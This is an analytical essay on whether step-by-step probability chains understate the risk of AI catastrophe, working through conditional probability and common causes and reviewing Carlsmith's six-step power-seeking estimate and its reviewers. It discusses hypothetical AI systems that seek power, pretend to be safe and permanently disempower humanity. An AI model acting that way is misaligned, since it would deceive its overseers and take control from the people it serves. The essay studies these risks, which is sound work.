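# Whether step-by-step estimates understate the risk of AI catastrophe when its causes interact

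## Estimating a catastrophe by breaking it into parts

A chain estimate gives the probability of an event by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that must all occur for it to happen. Some people estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence this way. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a comparably permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They list what would have to come true before AI caused one, give each item a probability, and multiply. Critics object that the resulting estimates are too low because the steps depend on one another and the same disaster could happen in ways the list leaves out. This objection contains several separate claims, which affect the estimate differently.

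Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no figure but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Stop trusting the extinction math*, by the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), adds Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at above 80% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95%. Few of these figures come with any explanation of how they were reached. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

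Organised forecasts are much lower. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a panel of experts put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, while a group of four AI models gave 0.47% and 6%. The institute counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least a tenth of the world's population. This differs from extinction and from the loss of human control over society, which some people also call doom. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing estimates directly because they differ in the events they cover, their deadlines and their assumptions.

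Differing definitions do not explain the whole spread. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger estimated the probability of the same event, an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%.

The size of the risk estimate affects what people think they should do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers also admits to having avoided the subject out of fear of where it might lead. Someone who came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years would find it hard to carry on as before. No precaution can remove more risk than exists, so an estimate that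 is too low also understates the most a precaution could be worth.

### Why people split the event up

People usually estimate a risk by counting how often the event has happened. Shendruk contrasts AI extinction with plane crashes, for which there are more than a hundred years of safety data. No comparable record exists for AI extinction, and nobody can build one by waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) makes this point through the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Tetlock dealt with vague forecasts by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and checking the outcome. That method is of little use when the forecast is that everyone will die.

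One way around the difficulty is to forecast smaller disasters, because people would survive to check the forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Harford thinks such cases might well teach us something about the larger ones.

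Another way to estimate the probability of a large event is to break the event into parts. Engineers have long done this for accidents too rare to count. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure of the whole system back to combinations of component failures, and they calculate the probability of the whole from the probabilities of the parts. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency turned away from numerical risk analysis and relied on qualitative methods. It reconsidered after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry took up numerical risk assessment after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

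The comparison with engineering makes estimates of AI risk look better supported than they are. Valves and pumps fail often enough for engineers to keep records of them, whereas the steps in an argument about AI are mostly one-off developments in technology and politics. Shendruk objects that no method helps when there is nothing to put into the equations. This seems too strong, because people have watched companies release products too early and governments respond to accidents, and such evidence can bear on a single step even when nobody has seen the whole sequence. But the objection holds for steps that lack such evidence, which remain guesses even after the event is split into parts.

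Splitting an estimate into steps also makes it easier to argue about. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report built around a six-step chain, gives numbers because he thinks they convey a view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. Two people who disagree about a chain can find the step where they differ, which they can't do if each gives only a total. Harford describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked what form it would take. A bare p(doom) similarly leaves out what the future would look like, which a list of steps at least begins to describe.

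### AND, OR and the chain rule

An outcome may need all of several conditions, which is an AND combination, or any one of them, which is an OR combination. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classifies models of catastrophe this way and notes that an AND combination is at most as probable as its least probable condition, while an OR combination is at least as probable as its most probable one. Real disasters usually mix the two, as when A and B together would cause the outcome and so would C alone. Each combination that is enough by itself is a route to the outcome. A route with no unnecessary conditions is a sufficient set, which epidemiologists call a sufficient cause.

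A traveller with early flights on winter mornings takes the train to the airport. The invented numbers below describe a thousand such mornings.

| Conditions | Mornings | Flights missed |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, train late | 120 | 60 |
| Snow, train on time | 80 | 8 |
| No snow, train late | 40 | 10 |
| No snow, train on time | 760 | 22 |
| All mornings | 1,000 | 100 |

Snow falls on 200 of 1,000 mornings, so its probability is 20%. The train runs late on 160, or 16%. Both happen on 120, so the probability of snow AND a late train is 12%. The probability of snow OR a late train is 24%, because adding 200 and 160 counts those 120 mornings twice, and subtracting them once leaves 240.

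A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. The probability of a late train given snow depends only on the 200 snowy mornings. The train is late on 120 of them, so the probability is 60%, far above the 16% for mornings in general. Two events are dependent when learning that one occurred changes the probability of the other, and independent when it does not. The dependence is positive if the probability rises and negative if it falls. Snow and late trains are positively dependent, while snow and an odd number on the traveller's ticket are presumably independent.

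Forecasters of AI risk sometimes report conditional probabilities directly. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-caused global catastrophe would be under different assumptions about technical progress. The median expert estimate for 2050 was 1% if progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. For 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%. Forecasters on both sides of the debate explained that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

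The chain rule connects conditional probabilities to AND combinations. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose that out of 1,000 mornings, it snows on 200, the train is also late on 120 of those, and a traveller misses a flight on 60 of those 120. The probability of snow is 200/1,000, the probability of a late train given snow is 120/200, and the probability of a missed flight given both is 60/120. When these are multiplied, the 200s and the 120s cancel, leaving 60/1,000, or 6%, the share of mornings on which all three events happen. The same cancelling works for any number of events, provided that no condition has probability zero. Multiplying conditional probabilities is therefore exact whether or not the events are independent. Independence only makes the calculation easier, because the conditional probabilities are then the same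 as the ordinary ones.

It follows that dependence between the steps is no objection to multiplying. It is an objection to multiplying the wrong numbers.

A conditional probability reflects what we learn from an event as well as what the event causes. A late train does not make it snow, but snow has fallen on 120 of the 160 mornings with a late train, so learning of a delay raises the probability of snow from 20% to 75%. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) treats this as a known flaw in conditional forecasts. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and then a bad economy after its victory is no evidence about the effect of its policies. This is a problem for someone choosing between policies, but the rule requires a chain estimate to include what we learn from each step. If an early step comes true, that may be evidence that the world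 is more dangerous than the estimator had supposed, and the probabilities of all the later steps should reflect this.

### How a chain can still come out too low

An estimator may use an ordinary probability where a conditional one is needed. Suppose someone gives the late train its overall 16% and forgets that the chain has already assumed snow. The product is then 20% × 16% × 50%, or 1.6%, when the right answer is 6%. Teachers at Stanford warn that failing to account for conditional information is a very common source of mistakes in statistics. The same mistake is easy to make with the institute's survey. Its experts gave 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 without assuming anything about progress, so that figure would be wrong in a chain whose earlier steps include rapid progress. The size of the error depends on how strongly the steps depend on one another. If the dependence is negative, the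 estimate is too high instead of too low.

A chain can also leave out routes to the outcome. The 6% is the correct probability that the traveller misses the flight after snow and a late train, but the total probability of missing the flight is 10%. On 18 of the thousand mornings the traveller misses it with only one of the two troubles present, and on 22 with neither, perhaps after oversleeping. Estimating the conditional probabilities more carefully will not recover those 40 mornings, because the chain does not include them. Carlsmith accepts this about the six-step argument and calls estimates based on it lower bounds, since a catastrophe of the kind in question could happen without all six premises being true. But the product is a lower bound only if the probabilities in it are right. If they are too high, a chain that leaves out routes can still overestimate the risk.

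An estimate can also go wrong because the individual probabilities are inaccurate. To catch the flight, the traveller has to wake up, find the passport, get to the station and so on. Suppose there are ten such steps, each with a 99% chance of going well given that the earlier ones did. The product is about 90%, which agrees with the table. If the estimator is uneasy about writing 99% and puts 95% each time, no single entry looks unreasonable, but the product falls to about 60%. Carlsmith also raises the worry that if people avoid very high probabilities, each added premise will tend to push the total down. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a misleadingly small probability by listing many stages, though the Arbital page that sets it out, *Multiple stage fallacy*, also applies the term to neglected routes and poor conditioning. Because the chain in this example ends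 in a good outcome, probabilities that are too low make catching the flight look too unlikely, and so make missing it look too likely.

These faults can occur together, and bad conditioning is sometimes hard to distinguish from bad judgement. An estimator may know the chain rule and still fail to imagine how different the world would look if the early steps had come true. AI forecasters can have this difficulty too. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It still helps to distinguish the faults, because they need different corrections. Better conditioning changes the probabilities within the chain, while a missing route to catastrophe has to be added alongside it. If estimators habitually give timid answers, it may help to use fewer steps or ask the questions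 differently.

### Too low compared with what?

To claim that a step-by-step estimate understates a risk, we need something to compare it with. The actual outcome is of little help. Missing one flight doesn't refute an estimate that the chance of missing it was 6%, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check the estimate.

One way to check a step-by-step estimate is to compare it with a fuller model of the same event. The chain of snow, late train and missed flight gives a probability of missing the flight that is four percentage points lower than the whole table gives, and the table shows where the difference comes from. Both models must use the same event and deadline. Errors in the fuller model also affect the comparison, and that model may have more entries that could be wrong.

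The other usable comparison is with the estimator's own considered view. Someone might get 6% by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, yet think on reflection that the real chance is nearer 15%. If both numbers are meant to describe the same event, at least one must be revised, but it need not be the multiplied estimate. Carlsmith observes that forecasting the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, can hide how many separate things must be true for it to hold, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better. A defence of multi-step reasoning in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* grants that enough stages and enough false modesty can make almost anything look improbable, but adds that people often err the other way, by failing to multiply the many probabilities that an argument needs.

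Neither the worried forecasters' estimate of 20% nor the sceptics' 0.12% shows that the other is wrong. To show that the sceptics' estimate was too low, a critic has to identify a step they conditioned badly, a route to catastrophe they missed, or a probability they shaded downward.

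## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and its reviewers

In his report, Carlsmith estimates the probability that people will lose control of AI systems and that those systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

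The chain has six steps, and the probability of each assumes that all the earlier ones have come true.

| Step | What must be true by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build APS systems at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
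| High-impact failures | Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022, a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised the total to above 10% but left the six numbers as they were, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about. Quite small changes would raise the product to 10%. For example, the first five steps could be 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, with the last still at 95%.

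### Reasons for the six numbers

The timelines figure is Carlsmith's own forecast, which draws on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion. He invites readers to substitute their own. Someone who is now sure that people can build such systems would use 100%, which would raise the product to about 8%. But that person should also reconsider the later steps, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment is that 50 years is a long time to make progress, and systems that arrive early would leave less time.

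Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives comes mostly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, and that collections of specialised systems might do the work instead. He is less sure how difficult alignment is. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but developers may only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. Training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to produce such a system. A dangerous system could look attractive by pretending to be safe, but Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that people will be looking out for.

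Carlsmith writes that conditioning on strong incentives and difficult alignment greatly raises his probability of high-impact failures, because developers are then probably building systems that would misbehave but are tempting to use anyway. He goes no higher than 65% because he expects smaller accidents to give warning first. A trillion-dollar failure would mean that people had not responded well enough to those warnings.

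This in turn ought to affect the probability of disempowerment, since people who have ignored the warnings so far may go on ignoring them. Carlsmith agrees that things would look dire by then. He still gives 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, and losing control of everything is far worse. His 40% is already conditional on the earlier steps, so a critic who finds it too low has to argue that those steps are stronger evidence of disempowerment than he allows.

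Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on any of these figures. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about. Such a range can arise without extreme guesses, since six steps at 46% each give about 1%, six at 61% give about 5%, and six at 86% give about 40%.

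He also has two doubts about the argument as a whole. It describes a very specific future, and he suspects that visions of this sort are usually wrong. He also discusses AI mostly with people who worry about it. He tried, hazily as he puts it, to allow for both doubts in his probabilities. A doubt about the whole argument should lower the final probability once, but taking a tenth off each of the six steps would lower it by almost half. Carlsmith does not explain how he spread the allowance across the steps, so it may have made his estimate lower than he intended.

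### Fewer steps and positive wording

Carlsmith names three biases that people see in arguments of this form: poor conditioning on the earlier steps, a total that depends too much on the number of steps, and neglect of other routes to the same conclusion.

Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version to check whether the number of steps had affected his estimate, and perhaps to check for poor conditioning as well. He kept the probability for timelines at 65%, lowered the one for alignment difficulty slightly to 35% because it no longer assumed strong incentives, and gave a 20% chance that misaligned systems would then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%.

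Carlsmith's shorter chain gives a slightly lower total than his six-step one, but it should have given a higher total if the extra steps had been lowering his estimate. The last three steps together come to 25% in the long chain, and he gives them 20% when he judges them all at once. This is weak evidence that the long chain was sound, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. He also doubts that the exercise does much to prevent bias.

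He also reversed the argument, so that each step gives the probability of avoiding the disaster if nothing has averted it so far. In the three-step version, there is a 35% chance that people can't build the systems by 2070. If they can, there is a 65% chance that alignment is not so much harder, and if it is that much harder, there is an 80% chance that the systems still don't disempower humanity. These three ways of avoiding disaster have total probabilities of 35%, 42% and 18%, which add up to about 95%. The result has to match the original version, since each number is 100% minus its counterpart. But someone who readily wrote 20% for a disaster may hesitate to write 80% for safety, in which case one of the two answers needs revising.

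The three-step version also shows how a short chain can hide conditions. Its last step, at 20%, covers a trillion-dollar failure, the growth of that failure into a total loss of power, and the judgement that this loss would be a catastrophe. Someone who estimates all of this at once may forget part of it and answer too high. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks it might well be valuable to expand the argument into many more steps, though he did not attempt it.

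### Catastrophes outside the chain

Carlsmith's result is a lower bound because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe, of which he gives examples. Someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to use. Researchers might build one out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Systems that lack one of the three APS properties might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, though he admits that the size of this correction is especially unprincipled. It would raise a 5% estimate by a fifth to two-fifths.

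Carlsmith does not expect the routes to catastrophe that his chain omits to matter more than the chain itself. If he learned that one of the premises was false, he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century. A critic who thinks companies will release unsafe systems whether or not they look safe may disagree. To that critic, the comparison in the alignment step hardly matters, and much of the risk lies outside the chain.

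Carlsmith deliberately estimates only the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. AI might also give too much power to the wrong people, or cause a catastrophe through faults unrelated to power-seeking. Even a perfect estimate of his event would therefore be too low as an estimate of all existential catastrophe from AI. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, put the probability of Carlsmith's event at 30% and that of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%.

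### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked a range of people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) collects the reviews that the reviewers agreed to make public, and he later added several more. The table leaves out two reviewers. Nate Soares used three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and arrived at more than 77%. He argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% is much too low. An anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001% but skipped one step and may have misread another.

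| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
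| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about two million times Thorstad's. Most of this difference comes from two steps. Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's for alignment difficulty and 190 times for disempowerment, while the other four steps together differ by a factor of only about 14. The two reviewers almost agree about when the systems will be possible and whether losing power to them would be a catastrophe.

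Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes the claim in a form strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. His 0.1% for alignment difficulty therefore rests on a specific objection, but the lack of a good argument for a claim is not enough to justify odds of a thousand to one against it. Raising that estimate to 10%, with his other numbers unchanged, would increase his total a hundredfold, from 0.00002% to 0.002%, which is still very low.

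The spread among the other reviewers has a different source. Kokotajlo's product is about a hundred times that of Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, and no single step explains this. The biggest difference is in alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's figure is five times Garfinkel's. His figures are about three times as high for disempowerment and two and a half times as high for timelines, and they are also higher for the remaining steps. Each difference would look ordinary in an argument about that step alone, but multiplying them produces an enormous gap because they all point in the same direction.

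Reviewers' disagreements about individual steps can also cancel out. The philosopher Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimate the risk at 2%, but Wallace doubts that APS systems will arrive by 2070 and expects serious failures if they do, while the engineer thinks almost the opposite. Although their totals match, evidence that APS systems were close would raise Wallace's estimate sharply and barely change the engineer's.

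Some of the disagreement may be about what the words mean. In Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel calls the report much clearer than almost anything else on the subject. But he finds it hard to give its central event a probability because he can't tell which outcomes count as disempowerment. He asks whether a world run by software copies of human minds would count. Carlsmith replies that it depends on whether the copies count as human and how far people intended the change, and that some versions would be borderline. The final step also depends on values. Aschenbrenner gives it only 50%, partly because the systems' values might be better than ours.

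### Where the total and the product disagree

Nine of the reviewers in the table gave a number for all six steps, and for eight of them the overall figure equals or is close to the product. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, but his overall figure is 65%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he explains that his real view is more pessimistic than the product for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. His review also gives a reason unrelated to multiplication, arguing that the views of people more pessimistic than himself deserve some weight.

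The gap is larger if we assume that APS systems will be possible by 2070, which Kokotajlo gives a 77% chance. On that assumption, his other five numbers imply a 57% chance of catastrophe, while an overall figure of 65% implies about 84%, unless some of the danger comes from simpler systems. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 16% rather than 43%.

Garfinkel's product was also lower than he expected, but he reported it anyway. It was 0.4%, and he commented afterwards that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased the result downward, even if the argument does need many things to be true. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this. The last column of the table therefore mixes Kokotajlo's considered view with a calculation that came out several times lower than Garfinkel expected. If Garfinkel had also given his considered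 view, the low end of the table would look less extreme.

Two reviewers are not many, and both may have trusted their intuition too much. A commenter on the reviews suggested being more wary of very low probabilities for a step than of very high ones. Giving one step 0.1% keeps the whole estimate at or below 0.1%, whatever the other steps' probabilities, while giving it 100% only has the same effect as leaving it out, which nobody finds outrageous.

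### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy then paid for a larger exercise. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the six premises to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They worked alone at first, then on a shared platform where they could challenge each other's views. Other superforecasters added their judgements, and everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives the medians of these final forecasts.

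| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median estimates for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. They thought it quite likely that people would be in a position to build dangerous systems, but very unlikely that this would end in permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith was particularly reluctant to defer to their 40% estimate for the final step, which he considers largely a question of ethics.

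The product of all six medians is 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that the superforecasters gave as their overall probability. Missing routes can't explain the difference, because the overall question also assumed that all six premises were true. But medians do not have to multiply in the way one person's probabilities do, so the difference does not show that multiplication cut the superforecasters' real estimate to a fifth. Suppose three people judge a two-step chain. One gives 10% and 90%, another 20% and 20%, and the third 90% and 10%. Their own products are 9%, 4% and 9%, so the median total is 9%. The median for each step is 20%, and those medians multiply to only 4%, even though each person multiplied correctly.

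Only a comparison within each forecaster's own answers could show whether working step by step changed their estimates. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* says that Good Judgment's survey included a new question about this problem, known as the multiple-stage fallacy. It asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's account of the results does not tally the answers.

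The superforecasters also answered simpler questions, giving a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%. That is higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's event, but it covers another 130 years and does not require his premises, so both figures can be right.

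Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat, without giving a new figure. The superforecasters' written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. But he reasoned that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, their lower ones should make him at least a little less worried.

He compares the result with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 forecasters debated such risks for several months. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction is a narrower event than Carlsmith's, since people could lose power permanently and survive, but the tournament's deadline is 30 years later. The tournament asked for the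 probability of the whole event without dividing it into steps, though some forecasters may have done so themselves. The superforecasters were about as sceptical without Carlsmith's six steps, so the steps can't be the main reason for their low estimates.

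## How dependence between steps changes the product

When someone multiplies ordinary probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones, a simple formula gives the size of the error for two steps. The correct probability of A and B is P(A) × P(B given A). Since P(B given A) is P(B) plus the amount by which learning of A changes it, we can write:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + P(A) × [P(B given A) − P(B)]

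The part before the plus sign is the answer for independent events. Statisticians call the part after it the covariance of A and B, which gives a shorter form:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + covariance

Textbooks usually define covariance as the average of a product minus the product of the averages. If each event is scored 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, this equals P(A and B) − P(A)P(B). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both events happen, so its average is P(A and B), and the averages of the separate scores are P(A) and P(B).

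For the winter traveller, snow falls on 20% of mornings and the train is late on 16%, and multiplying these gives 3.2%. Snow raises the probability of a late train to 60%, so both happen on 12% of mornings. The difference of 8.8 percentage points is 20% of the 44-point rise in the probability of a late train.

### Two steps with a common cause

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, each with a probability of 50%. If they are independent, the probability of both is 25%.

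Suppose that both steps depend on how careful AI developers are. If developers are careless, each step has a probability of 90%, and if they are careful, each has a probability of 10%. Careless and careful developers are equally likely, and nothing else connects the steps. Each step still has a probability of 50% overall, so multiplying the two gives 25%. But the probability of both steps happening is 81% with careless developers and 1% with careful ones, which averages to 41%. The difference of 16 percentage points is the covariance.

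A common cause can also push two steps in opposite directions. If it made one step 90% likely and the other 10% likely, the probability of both would be 9% whichever step was the more likely one, and the covariance would be minus 16 points. Stronger dependence could lower the probability of both to 0%, if each step rules out the other, or raise it to 50%, if they always occur together. It can't exceed 50%, because both steps can't occur more often than either one does.

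In the example of careless and careful developers, the product of 25% is too low because the second step should have been given a probability of 82%, not 50%. Once the first step has happened, the odds that developers are careless rise from even to nine to one. There is then a 90% chance that they are careless and the second step is 90% likely, and a 10% chance that they are careful and it is 10% likely, which comes to 82% overall. Multiplying 50% by 82% gives the correct 41%. An estimator might find 82% surprisingly high for a step that had seemed 50% likely, and settle on about 60%. The product would then be 30%, still well below 41%.

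Dependence can change the product by a larger factor when the steps are less probable. Two steps at 90% each have a joint probability of 81% if they are independent, and between 80% and 90% however they depend on each other. Two steps at 10% each have a joint probability of 1% if they are independent, but positive dependence could raise it to 10%. A critic who thinks dependence has distorted an estimate should therefore check its less probable steps first.

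### From two steps to six

The effect grows with the length of the chain. Six independent steps at 50% each have a 1.6% chance of all happening. If all six share the cause just described, the probability is about 27%, or 17 times as high. Nearly all of that 27% comes from the half of cases in which developers are careless, where each step has a 90% chance and all six together have a 53% chance. The correct probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps happening, are 50%, 82%, 89%, and about 90% for each of the last three steps.

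The table varies the strength of the common cause while keeping every step at 50% overall.

| Probability of each step, careless / careful | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% (independent) | 25% | 1.6% |
| 60% / 40% | 26% | 2.5% |
| 70% / 30% | 29% | 5.9% |
| 80% / 20% | 34% | 13% |
| 90% / 10% | 41% | 27% |
| 100% / 0% | 50% | 50% |

A common cause that barely changes the joint probability of two steps can substantially change that of six. If the cause is equally likely to set every step's probability at 60% or 40%, the probability of two steps both happening rises only from 25% to 26%, but the probability of all six happening rises by more than half, from about 1.6% to 2.5%. An estimator who finds each pair of steps nearly independent may therefore still misjudge the overall probability.

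A commenter on the forum LessWrong gives an example of the most extreme case of dependence. A jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance that the first hundred beans drawn are all blue is a third, because if the first is blue the others must be too. Multiplying a third by itself a hundred times, as if the draws were independent, gives practically zero.

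These figures are invented, so they can't show how strongly the steps towards an AI catastrophe depend on one another. People's estimates for Carlsmith's chain provide some evidence, but of a different kind of dependence.

### Reviewers who are high or low throughout

Ten people, including Carlsmith, gave a probability for each of his six steps. One natural way to combine their answers is to average the ten figures for each step and multiply the six averages. Another is to multiply each person's six figures and average the ten products.

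| Whose figures | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply for each person, then average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Without Kokotajlo | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Without Kokotajlo and Lifland | 3.0% | 4.0% |

If the reviewers' answers to different steps were unrelated, the two methods would give about the same result. The results differ because people who give a high figure for one step tend to give high figures for others. Much of the difference comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose products make up 70% of the total for all ten, although some difference remains without them.

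This is dependence between reviewers' opinions, which need not reflect any dependence between the events. A reviewer's general pessimism does not make AI systems harder to align or governments slower to respond. The two methods would still give different results if every reviewer had conditioned each step perfectly, so the gap between 5.6% and 10.6% does not show that Carlsmith, or anyone else in the group, gave too low a total.

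A reader who can't tell which of the ten reviewers to believe, and trusts them all equally, should average their products, which gives 10.6%. For this reader, uncertainty about who is right makes the steps dependent, because it raises or lowers several probabilities at once, as developers' carelessness did in the invented example. Somebody might be able to reduce the danger by making developers more careful, whereas finding out which reviewer was right would change only our estimate of it.

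In 2023, the forum writer AronT looked for this pattern by correlating the reviewers' answers to each pair of steps. AronT used the logarithms of the odds, which spread out differences between very low probabilities and between very high ones. More of the correlations were positive than AronT would have expected by chance. Reviewers who gave higher probabilities for alignment difficulty tended to give higher ones for disempowerment, and the same was true of incentives and high-impact failures. Among the ten people in the table, the ordinary correlation between the figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment is 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

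AronT suggests that people apply the same general beliefs to several steps. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps may think a jump will both break our alignment methods and let AI systems overpower us before we can react. Someone who thinks society handles strong incentives badly will expect people both to build these systems and to use them unsafely.

The analysis is weak evidence, and AronT says readers should put almost no trust in it. It covers only about a dozen reviewers. The correlations are not independent, so the significance test is not valid. AronT also had to spread Soares' three figures, all high, over six steps, which added one more person who was pessimistic throughout.

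### What an early surprise says about later steps

People often estimate a risk because someone else thinks it is much higher than they do. AronT argues that if the early steps then happen against the estimator's expectations, this is evidence for the other person's view of the world, and the estimator should trust that view more when judging the later steps.

AronT compares this to an investor who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the investor should hesitate to do the same with Boeing, even if the reasons for the trades were unrelated. The losses suggest that market prices reflect information the investor lacks, but not what that information is. Forecasters find this hard to allow for, because they can defer to someone whose predictions keep coming true but can't easily learn to think like that person.

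A mathematical version of this argument uses a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. AronT argues from known theorems that if a simple procedure keeps producing true statements, a logical inductor eventually expects the next one to be true. This result is about the long run, so it doesn't show how much someone should change their mind after two or three steps.

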